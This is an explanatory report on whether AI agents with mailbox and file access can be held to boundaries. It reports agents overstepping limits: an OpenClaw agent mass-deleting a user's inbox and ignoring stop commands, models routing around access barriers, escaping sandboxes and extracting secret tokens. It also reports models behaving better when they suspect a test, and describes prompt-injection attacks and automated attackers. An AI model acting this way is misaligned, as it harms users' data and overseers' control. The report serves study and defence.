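# Can an AI agent with access to your email and files be held to boundaries?

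## What happens when an AI agent is given a mailbox and a file store?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. Tools let some of that text trigger actions, such as searching a mailbox, saving a draft or deleting a file. The term has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, offers a workable definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user.

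*Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes how people have begun to let AI agents handle their email. The agent reads all incoming mail and picks out what to ignore. It drafts some replies for the user to approve, sends others on its own, and can accept or decline meetings through a connected calendar. One such agent is OpenClaw, an open-source program released in November 2025 that runs on the user's own computer. More established assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot can do the same, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026).

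A mailbox is unusually sensitive because it holds a person's correspondence and also receives the password-reset messages for most of their other accounts. Anyone who can read and delete mail there can often take over those accounts. A file store adds important documents, such as tax returns.

It is hard to know how many people have granted this access. Most of the surveys come from companies with something to sell, and they seem to define "agent" differently. The most direct figures come from a 2026 consumer survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* quotes the survey as finding that consumers had given agents access to email (36%), cloud storage (29%), calendars (27%) and financial accounts (20%). TechRadar does not say what group these percentages are based on, so they cannot be read as shares of all adults. Menlo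 also has a stake in the market. Its report on business spending, *2026* (2026), appears under a banner in which the firm congratulates Anthropic on its stock-market listing and calls itself a partner.

Other surveys differ widely. In June 2026 a survey of 7,675 US adults for Channel V Media, a public relations firm, found that 8% currently used agentic AI. In October the fraud-prevention company SEON surveyed 2,026 US adults and found that 68% used an agent at least once a week (The Paypers, *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents*). Adoption is unlikely to have grown that much in four months. More likely, the respondents had different things in mind. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Channel V Media's release does not disclose how the survey defined an agent.

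A poll with more reliable sampling points to the low end, at least for the spring. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 2,021 US adults in March for the research group Epoch AI. Among those who had used an AI service in the past week, 9% had ever used a system that completed tasks autonomously, which is between 4% and 5% of all adults. Among the same users, 27% had used AI inside another app, and the poll gave Gemini in Gmail as one example. Ipsos did not ask whether anyone had connected a mailbox.

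Companies appear to be further along in giving agents access. In a 2026 survey of 501 IT and security professionals at US organizations with 1,000 to 10,000 employees, 49% said their organization gave agents access to email or messaging, and 56% said it gave them access to cloud storage. IRONSCALES, which ran the survey, sells email security and so profits from concern about the subject.

### One turn of the loop

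For example, a user might have 4,000 messages in a mailbox and a folder of tax returns in a connected file store. One morning the user tells the agent to "go through today's mail, draft replies, send nothing". One of the day's messages is a stranger's request to forward the latest tax return.

The model reaches the mailbox only through the harness, the ordinary software that assembles the model's input, carries out its tool calls and holds its credentials. Everything the agent does that morning passes through the harness.

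The harness first fills the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at one step. It usually starts with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company that built the agent about its role and manner, and perhaps a few prohibitions. Descriptions of the available tools follow: search mail, open a message, save a draft, send a message, search files, and open a file. The user's request comes next. The 4,000 messages stay in the mailbox, and the model has to use the tools to retrieve the ones it needs.

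The model then outputs text. If the text is an ordinary sentence, the harness shows it to the user. If it has an agreed structure, it is a tool call, which names a tool and fills in the details, in this case a mail search limited to today's date. A tool call is only a request, so nothing has happened in the mailbox yet, and the harness may still refuse.

If it goes ahead, it sends the search to the mail service with an access token, a credential that lets software use an account. The mail service issued this token when the user clicked "allow" to connect the agent. The token has a scope, the list of operations it permits, such as reading or sending messages. The service checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the operation. It has no record of the words "send nothing" and no way to determine what led the model to make the request.

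The service then returns its results, and the harness adds them to the context window as text. The model runs again on the longer input and outputs its next call, perhaps to open the first message. The cycle repeats until the model writes a closing note to the user instead of calling a tool. At one call per turn, opening and answering a dozen messages takes about two dozen turns, and any of them could go wrong.

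Consider the turn just after the harness has opened the stranger's message. The context window now holds two requests in plain English about what to do next, one from the user and one from the stranger. If the model follows the stranger's, that is a prompt injection: text from a third party, placed in content the agent reads, that makes it act against its user's wishes. The Frontier Model Forum traces the attack to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Its own example is close to this one, an email with hidden instructions that lead an agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. (The Frontier Model Forum also uses the term for attacks that a user types in directly, but with a mailbox the danger comes from the people who write to it.)

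The token is a separate problem because it usually grants much more access than the request needs. The user asked about today's mail, but a token that permits reading will typically open all 4,000 messages. If the product can send mail at all, the token probably permits sending at any time, including this morning.

This conflicts with an old principle of computer security, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder called least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They held that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, chiefly to limit the damage from an accident or error. The morning's task, read strictly, requires permission to read one day's messages and save drafts.

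Nudge Security, a vendor that monitors its customers' software connections, found that workplace agents often run on the credentials of whoever created them, so an agent built by a sales manager can reach whatever the manager can. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026), which covers the vendor's report, adds that this access lasts until someone revokes it, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool. It also notes that the logs show the employee's name, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which actions were the agent's. Account providers can narrow this access, but business customers and developers complained when Google unveiled new controls in late November 2026 on how AI assistants reach Gmail, according to The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*.

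### Written rules and enforced boundaries

The loop leaves two places where "send nothing" could take effect.

A ban on sending email can be left as a written rule, which is a limit stated in natural language in the model's input. A written rule works only if the model follows it, so here the model must never make a send call, on any turn. Training makes that more likely. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers teach their models an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt takes precedence over text from untrusted users and third parties. But training produces only a tendency, however strong, and if the model makes even one send call, the mail service will act on it.

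Alternatively, someone can build the limit into the software. The harness might offer no send tool, or the token's scope might exclude sending. Then, even if the model outputs a valid request to send the tax return to the stranger, nothing leaves the mailbox. This is an enforced boundary, a limit that software or hardware outside the model applies and that is meant to hold whatever the model outputs.

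A harness may not limit an agent as intended, because people misconfigure software and software has bugs. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. O'Reilly warned that a misconfigured panel could let an outsider read every credential the agent used. A narrow tool list in the harness does little to protect a mailbox once an outsider has the token and can access the mail service directly.

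Some safeguards outside the model are not enforced boundaries either. Many products run a classifier, a second model trained to flag malicious instructions, over the agent's inputs or outputs. Its verdict is a statistical guess, so the Frontier Model Forum groups classifiers under "probabilistic" controls, which reduce how often attacks succeed. These are separate from "deterministic" controls, such as limits on tool access, which no wording in the context window can override.

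Written rules are still useful alongside enforced ones, because they can express things that no permission system can. A user might reasonably tell a drafting assistant to "be tactful with my sister" or "leave out anything my employer would mind". A program can check an operation, a folder, a date or a recipient's address, but not whether a message is tactful.

Enforcing boundaries also makes an agent less useful. *Agentic Email* describes one person who gives the agent read-only access to the mail and no internet connection. The agent writes proposed replies to a text file for the person to review. The file is plain text so that no instructions can hide in the formatting. The essay acknowledges that this setup is far less capable than an agent with full access. It would work very well for a user who wants nothing sent, but someone would have to loosen the restrictions before the agent could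 confirm a dentist's appointment.

### What could go wrong with one morning's mail

The simplest failure happens without an attacker. The agent does something the user did not want while carrying out an innocent request. For example, a message might ask for an answer by noon, and the agent sends a reply when it should have saved a draft. Or it tidies the inbox without being asked and deletes a receipt. Krebs on Security describes a similar case, in which an OpenClaw agent used by Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, began mass-deleting an inbox despite an instruction to confirm before acting. Even an enforced ban on sending would not have helped Yue, because deletion is a separate operation that needs its own limit.

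The agent might also do what the stranger asks. It would search the file store for the latest return, attach it to a reply and send it, and each step would look like ordinary office work. The programmer Simon Willison calls the conditions for this kind of theft the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The user's agent has all three. Removing any one should break the attack. For email, the Frontier Model Forum suggests processing only messages from trusted senders, narrowing the agent's access to the inbox, or allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients. Some risk would remain. An agent that can save drafts but not send them could still address one to the stranger and attach the return, and a user working quickly through a folder of drafts might send it without noticing.

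In the last failure, the sender is genuine and the agent breaks no rule. Suppose the user's landlord writes the same morning to ask for proof of income, and replying is what the user asked the agent to do. The agent opens the tax folder and writes a draft that gives the user's income but also mentions a spouse's earnings and a deduction for medical treatment. The user skims it, sees the right number in the first line and sends it. The landlord now has private information that the user did not mean to share. Removing the agent's permission to send email would not have prevented this, because the user sent the reply. Blocking its access to the tax folder would have, but then the agent could not have answered the landlord. The user was willing to show the landlord one line of the return but not the others, and neither the morning's instruction nor the token's scope recorded the difference.

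## How far do written instructions constrain an agent?

If every message in the mailbox is harmless, no other instruction in the context window conflicts with the user's "send nothing," and a current model will nearly always comply. The exceptions still matter, because a single forbidden send call can cause harm.

### How training makes a model follow instructions

A language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text from the text in its context window. The software running the model picks one fragment, adds it to the end and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. In the first stage of training, on a very large body of text, the model only learns to continue text plausibly. Given "draft replies, send nothing", a model at this stage might well add a third instruction instead of following the first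 two.

Developers therefore train the model further. People or other models grade its responses, and training adjusts the weights to make responses like the highly graded ones more probable. The same method works for tool calls. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test report released with the company's September model, describes training on a large and varied set of examples of how OpenAI's principles apply in practice. Some of these examples teach "what common sense looks like in agentic environments".

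The instruction hierarchy, which the Frontier Model Forum lists among developers' defenses, refines this training. OpenAI researchers proposed it in 2024, when models tended to give all the text in the context window much the same authority. They ranked the developer's system prompt first, then the user's instructions, then text that arrives through tools, such as a web page or an email. They trained the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with the higher-ranked ones and to ignore those that conflicted with them.

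The method now works very well on the tests that developers set for it. OpenAI reports a score of 99.99% for GPT-6 Astra on tests in which a user tries to override higher-ranked instructions, and considers the test saturated, meaning that it is too easy to tell good models apart. (How often outsiders succeed through the mail itself is a separate matter.)

No part of the model checks a finished tool call against the user's rule and blocks it if the two conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that a model sends a forbidden email in one of every 10,000 turns. An agent that takes 24 turns a day takes 8,760 a year, which gives it about a 58% chance of sending at least one forbidden email in that time. Real failures are unlikely to be spread so evenly. An agent might go months without one and then fail repeatedly in a situation that its training examples did not cover.

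The hierarchy also does little to resolve conflicts between instructions from the same person. "Clear out my inbox" and "keep anything important" both come from the user, so they have the same rank. The hierarchy can only help with instructions that are still in the context window.

### What happened to Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the Meta alignment director whose OpenClaw agent began mass-deleting her mail, gave a public account of how it happened.

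For weeks Yue had been trying out the agent on what she called a toy inbox, asking it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and this worked well. She then gave it her real inbox. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces on his weblog, she asked it to check that inbox too and suggest what it would remove, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

The real inbox was much larger, and at some point it no longer fit in the context window. Many harnesses handle this by compaction, in which a model summarizes the older part of the session and the harness replaces the original text with the summary. The model no longer has anything the summary leaves out. A summary of a long email session could easily keep the list of messages and drop one clause of the opening request. Yue believes this is what happened. She wrote that during the compaction the agent "lost my original instruction".

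The agent then began deleting emails. Yue's screenshot of the chat shows it searching the inbox 20 messages at a time and issuing commands to clear it. One command includes a comment describing a "nuclear option", which was to trash everything from before February 15 that was not already on the agent's keep list. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what was going on. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on and killed the processes. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

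Yue's own explanation, that the agent lost the prohibition during compaction, is plausible but incomplete. It would explain why nothing held the agent back, but not quite why it started deleting, since the rest of the request was only for suggestions. Another user on X suspected that Yue had standing instructions telling the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that before the incident she had removed every such line she could find. She wrote that she might have missed one, but "that's the part I haven't figured out yet".

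The lost instruction also does not explain why the stop messages failed, since Yue typed them after the deletions had begun. Perhaps the harness held new messages back until the agent had finished its current run, in which case the model never received them and better training would have made no difference. Or the model may have received them and carried on anyway. Yue's posts do not show which happened.

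Yue called it a rookie mistake and said that the toy inbox had made her overconfident. The mistake is easy to make because a small inbox does not fill the context window, so weeks of good results with one don't show how the agent behaves after compaction. Anyone who tests an agent on 50 messages before connecting it to 4,000 has the same problem.

Afterwards the agent wrote an apology and reported that it had saved a hard rule to its memory: show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute. This is another written rule, and it can't affect the agent until the harness loads it.

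### Tests of agents that still have their instructions

An agent can also break a rule that is still in its context window. OpenAI tested its models for this in realistic workplace software for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. Every task could be completed safely, but OpenAI designed the tasks to invite mistakes, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complex permissions. It counted "misaligned outcomes", meaning unintended consequences such as a data leak or an unauthorized payment.

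The models attempted these tasks both with and without a confirmation policy in their input. The policy consists of written instructions for when the agent must pause for the user's approval, such as before making a purchase or sending certain messages. Without it, the models had no special instructions about when to ask the user. The released product includes the policy by default.

| Misaligned outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
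|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

(Some of the rates for single categories are higher than the overall rate, presumably because each covers only the tasks in which that mistake was possible.)

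The written policy cut the overall rate by more than half for Sol, the older model, and cut its unauthorized transactions by about four fifths. It made little difference overall for Astra. Astra also did better without the policy than Sol did with it, so here a better-trained model helped more than a written rule. OpenAI trains Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so it may already do most of what the policy asks. In that case, its remaining mistakes would mostly be ones the policy does not prevent.

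The policy does not seem to have reduced data exfiltration, in which information goes somewhere it should not. Astra's rate was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. OpenAI gives no sample sizes, and the 0.2-point gap is probably noise. A likely reason the policy did not help is that an agent can pause only before an action it has recognized as risky. A purchase is easy to recognize, but sending a file to a colleague looks like ordinary work unless the agent can tell that the colleague should not see it, and its context window often lacks the facts it would need.

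OpenAI also tested restrictions set by the environment rather than by the user. Each run began just after the agent had met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error, and the correct response was to respect it. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Similarly, an agent that cannot open a user's tax folder might retrieve an old copy of the return from sent mail. This behavior is hard to train away partly because, although a user who locked the folder on purpose would be dismayed, one who forgot to unlock it might be grateful.

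The models did much better after an outright refusal. In a separate test, an automated reviewer blocked a command and told the agent not to attempt anything similar. Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying much the same command, and Astra never did. The two tests used different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but the gap between 5% and 64% for Sol suggests that spelling out a restriction matters a good deal.

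None of these percentages measures how often the models fail in everyday use. OpenAI made the workplace tasks hard, started the other runs at the point where the model would be tempted to overstep, and left out the extra safeguards in its products. A simulation based on 54,218 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, came closer to an everyday rate. OpenAI kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, had the new model produce that turn, and used a monitoring model to check the result. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%, or about one in 1,600) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) for behavior that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The rate may differ for office email, since these were programming tasks at an AI company, and the monitor may have missed some cases.

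Two other sets of tests show how much the wording of a rule can affect an agent's behavior. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Everything was simulated. When the task description did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When the institute changed the description to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500.

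O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, found something similar with Anthropic's Claude models. They gave the models routine tasks inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Each sandbox had a deliberate weakness, and something useful for the task lay outside the sandbox. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, the researchers built 26 such sandboxes and left out any wording that would have authorized the model to leave. The four most recent models looked or reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

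The researchers then added a description of the sandbox and six written rules to the system prompt. One rule prohibited reading the host computer's files outside the workspace. Another required the model to stop and report when its task needed access it did not have. With these additions, the models reached outside 68% to 96% less often. For the recent models, the rate fell to about 2% or less.

### Four reasons why a rule fails

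Taken together, these cases point to at least four causes, and what fixes one of them may do nothing for the others.

An agent may lose a rule when the harness summarizes earlier text, as Yue thinks happened with hers. The harness can prevent this by keeping standing rules out of the text it summarizes and inserting them in full on every turn. This uses a little space in the context window.

A rule can also be ambiguous. OpenAI attributes most of its coding agent's misbehavior to a mix of overeagerness to finish the task and a permissive reading of instructions, in which anything the user has not clearly prohibited counts as allowed. In one simulated task, the user wanted an hourly helper to fix failing code checks and merge the results. Astra set up the helper, but also enabled every available action across its chat, source-control and task-system connections and turned off approval for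 individual actions. In another, the user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages.

Instructions about email have similar gaps. "Don't delete anything" leaves open whether the agent may archive a message, mark it as spam or unsubscribe from a mailing list. The tests by the UK institute and Anthropic suggest that more explicit wording helps, but users cannot anticipate every action they would object to.

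Agents sometimes break a clear rule to complete a task. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June, Anthropic acknowledged that the model sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Anthropic's researchers also analyzed the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it runs, and concluded that it was "aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking them.

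"Aware" is a strong word. More cautiously, the model's internal activity represents the action as a transgression as the model carries it out. Even on that reading, the finding counts against the idea that the model failed to register that it was doing something wrong, and it casts doubt on how much a reminder would achieve. This fits the Siren results reported by Clubic, in which Mythos 5 reached outside the sandbox in nearly a quarter of scenarios even with all six rules in its system prompt.

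In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to poor operational security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

Those incidents also illustrate the fourth cause, a rule that the model applies to the wrong facts. The test instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the open internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A rule like "attack only simulated targets" protects nobody if the model believes that everything it can reach is simulated. The false premise was probably not the only cause,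 since Anthropic also found motivated reasoning.

In a mailbox, the likeliest mistake of this kind concerns permission. "Don't send without my approval" fails if the agent takes something else for approval. In the UK institute's tests, Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead when only automated messages had come back (27%). In some of those cases its own reasoning had identified the messages as automated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, contains a related finding. The new model was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints. But it accepted claims of authorization that it had no way to verify more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. So a model can get better at following "only with approval" while remaining too easily satisfied that it has approval. (A harness can require the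 user's click before it carries out a send call, which takes that judgment away from the model.)

### How far the newer models have come

Newer models break rules much less often, and the change has been quick, so there is good reason for optimism. In April 2026 Anthropic described its Mythos Preview model as "greatly improved" over earlier internal versions, but added that reckless and deceptive behaviors "do not appear to be completely absent". Both phrases appear in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

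Anthropic has since reported results for three successive models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. The share of scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox fell from 39% for Mythos 5 (June) to 21% for Mythos 5.1 (September) and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 (November), according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Siren's narrower measure counts only misuse that no reasonable reading of the task would permit. That rate fell from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and to between 0.6% and 1.6% for the four most recent models.

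Training is the most likely reason for the improvement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic added training examples aimed at this behavior, and that O'Rahilly told Wired they could be a main reason. The researchers still struggle to explain the drop, according to Clubic, although they saw Mythos 5.2's use of outside resources decline during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that works by trial and reward.

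If the trend continues, a clearly written rule may soon be reliable enough for most of what people ask an agent to do with their mail, and it arguably already is for low-stakes jobs. With explicit rules in the prompt, the recent Claude models overstepped their limits in at most about one in 50 scenarios designed to provoke violations. Ordinary mail should provoke them much less often. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews Anthropic's system cards in detail and often disagrees with them, tentatively accepted the company's judgment that the risk from misalignment in its newest model remains low.

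The main reason for doubt is that the models often recognize a test. In the Siren runs, the four recent models' reasoning mentioned that they might be in an evaluation in 43% to 67% of scenarios. The figures were 29% and 36% for the two older models, which behaved worse. The researchers cannot tell how much of the newer models' caution comes from training and how much from suspecting a test. If suspicion explains much of it, the same models may be less careful in a real mailbox, where nothing looks staged.

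The same problem arises with Astra. Apollo Research, an outside group, tested it for deception and sabotage and found that it voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Partly for that reason, Apollo did not treat the low rates of misbehavior it found as substantial evidence in either direction. Transformer, an AI policy publication, raised the concern that Astra might be behaving well to pass the tests.

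OpenAI reanalyzed the simulated coding tasks, excluding every case in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, which makes it less likely that Astra improved only because it behaves better when it suspects a test. That explanation remains possible because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic's June system card reports that its own models sometimes do this.

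Anthropic states in its documentation for managed agents that model behavior is not a security control, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). It warns that an agent may take actions the user did not request on outside websites, and may try another route when blocked. It recommends limiting the agent's network access to a list of destinations it needs and reviewing that list regularly.

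## Why can a stranger's email override the user's instructions?

Before the model processes the text in its context window, software splits it into tokens, which are short fragments such as words or parts of words. These tokens are unrelated to the access token that opens a mail account. Each one corresponds to a number, and the model receives the numbers as one long sequence. In the example, that sequence runs from the system prompt through the user's "send nothing" to the stranger's request for the tax return, so the stranger's words enter the model's calculation in the same way as the user's.

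The harness marks where each piece of text came from by placing special tokens around the system prompt, the user's message and the result of each tool call. A careful harness also stops anyone from forging these tokens in an email. But the tokens are also part of the sequence, and nothing in the model switches off instructions that follow a "tool result" token. The model gives those instructions less weight only as far as its training in the instruction hierarchy has taught it to.

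An agent that ignored every request in an email would be useless, because a mail assistant mostly handles requests. If the dentist's office asks the user to confirm Tuesday's appointment, the agent should draft a reply confirming it. The dentist's request and the stranger's both come from outside and are both in plain English, but the user would want the agent to act only on the dentist's. The agent has to infer that from whatever else is in the context window.

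In late 2025, researchers at the security company Straiker demonstrated an attack that exploited this difficulty in Comet, a Perplexity web browser with a built-in agent that users can connect to Gmail and Google Drive. In their scenario, as The Hacker News describes it, the user asks the agent to check the mail and complete any recent organizing tasks. The attacker has sent an email with polite instructions for routine tidying of the Drive, including deleting some files. The agent treats this as one of the tasks and moves real files to the trash without asking for confirmation.

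Prompt injection in the usual broad sense doesn't require a trick, though The Hacker News writes that the attack relies on neither a jailbreak nor a prompt injection, apparently because the email uses no trick to override the model's instructions. The lack of trickery arguably makes the attack harder to stop, since a filter that looks for suspicious wording would find only a polite note about housekeeping. The user's request also made things worse by telling the agent to take its tasks from the mailbox, which anyone can send email to.

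### Why the fix for databases does not carry over

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem, called SQL injection, for nearly 30 years. Many websites keep their records in databases that accept commands in a language called SQL. A careless programmer might build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a form, such as a surname. A visitor who types SQL instead can make the database run it, and may be able to read or change every record.

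SQL injection has a reliable fix, the parameterized query. The website's program sends the database a command with a placeholder where the surname belongs, and sends the surname separately. The database treats whatever fills the placeholder as a value to look up. If a visitor enters SQL code as a surname, the database searches for a customer with that name and finds nobody. The fix doesn't depend on detecting attacks, so it also works against new ones.

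David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that it is dangerous to expect a similar fix for prompt injection. The post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, points out that a language model has nothing like the placeholder. A database handles commands and values differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, label the untrusted text or scan it for attacks. David C sees all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. Labelling makes attacks harder, but blocking known phrases helps much less because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

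David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a highly privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its access. An agent that holds a user's access token and reads a stranger's mail fits this description well. Programmers can usually repair ordinary confused deputies, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises reducing both the chance of an attack and the damage it can do, and perhaps not using a language model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable.

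This argument rules out a guarantee like the one parameterized queries provide, but it doesn't show how often a well-trained model will fail. In principle, such a model could fail almost never. People also receive instructions and information in one stream of text, and most accountants would not send a client's tax return to a stranger who asked for it. Only tests can show how close models have come to that standard.

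### Training a model against attacks

The most effective training method so far seems to be adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and reward it for resisting. People can't write attacks quickly enough to supply the number and variety that training needs. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated replacement, a model that the company trained to attack other models.

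OpenAI built a large set of realistic scenarios, each specifying what the attacker controlled, such as the body of an email or part of a file, and what counted as a successful attack. The attacking model, GPT-Red, wrote an attack, saw how the defending model responded and tried again. It earned a reward when the attack succeeded. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack while still finishing the user's original task, because a model that refused to read email would be safe but useless. OpenAI trained both sides at once, so as the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks to keep earning rewards.

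OpenAI tested GPT-Red against the older GPT-5.1 on a copy of scenarios from a public attack competition. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, the generation that includes Sol. One type of attack that had worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time worked on Sol less than 10% of the time. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

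GPT-6 Astra continues this approach. It resisted 99.79% of attacks on OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection, where the malicious text comes from a third party. That is up from 96.23% previously, so the failure rate fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480.

This is a large improvement, but OpenAI's own automated attacker supplied the attacks, and Astra's training used the same approach. A model can become very good at resisting one attacker's methods and remain weaker against another's, so tests with attacks from outside the company are more informative.

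### How often attacks still succeed

Many of the outside attacks come from Gray Swan, a company that develops tools for testing AI systems. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, about 3%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

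Gray Swan has since turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. It chose attacks that worked on several models, so they are harder to resist than a random selection. For each scenario, the benchmark estimates the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts. Anthropic published the first four rows below in its system cards of July and September 2026, and OpenAI published the last two.

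| Model | Attacks in the set | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 1,130 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 1,130 | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (September) | 1,804 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | 1,804 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (September) | 1,810 | not stated | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 1,810 | not stated | 8.5% |

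Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% are not directly comparable, because they come from different sets of attacks. Both Opus 5 and Sol did worse on the larger sets, which added attacks from a later competition. It is fairer to compare Astra's result with Opus 5's 4.8%, which comes from a set that seems almost the same as Astra's. The test conditions still differed, because OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic tested Opus 5 without its protections against prompt injection but with other safety filters, which sometimes pass a request to an older model.

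The risk also depends on how the agent reaches the mail. Fable 5.1's 1.0% is an average over three kinds of work. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used tool calls. The mail agent in the example uses tool calls, so it is closest to the 0.0% case, while an agent that clicks through webmail as a person would is closer to the 4.1% case.

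Anthropic also tested Opus 5 on 129 of its own browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded with "auto mode" on, a setting that scans incoming content for injected instructions and separately checks the agent's tool calls. With both safeguards off, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios. The product Anthropic tested always runs the scan, so that figure probably overstates the danger to its users, but those who leave auto mode off can't assume that every attack will fail. Even with auto mode on, attacks could still succeed in around 2% of scenarios like these, because the sample was small.

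Fixed sets of attacks can also mislead because a model may do well against known attacks and fail against new ones, as Anthropic acknowledges. Gray Swan therefore also makes an automated attacker called Shade, which improves its attacks through practice. In September Anthropic reported results for a stronger version of Shade, which made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 90.93% of attempts. Scanning the incoming content cut this to 18.21%, but Shade still got through at least once in every scenario.

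The same system card reports a 0.4% failure rate for Opus 5 against a single attack from the benchmark. The gap between 0.4% and 91% comes mostly from the attacker, although the tasks also differed. Shade had trained on the same scenarios used in the test, an advantage that Anthropic considers unrealistic. Still, users can't rely on any single failure rate for Opus 5.

Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 56.87% of attempts, but only after a safety filter had passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The filter exists to prevent misuse in areas such as hacking, so it should rarely affect ordinary mail. But a user who chose an agent for its resistance to injection may sometimes get one that is more vulnerable.

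### What repeated attempts add up to

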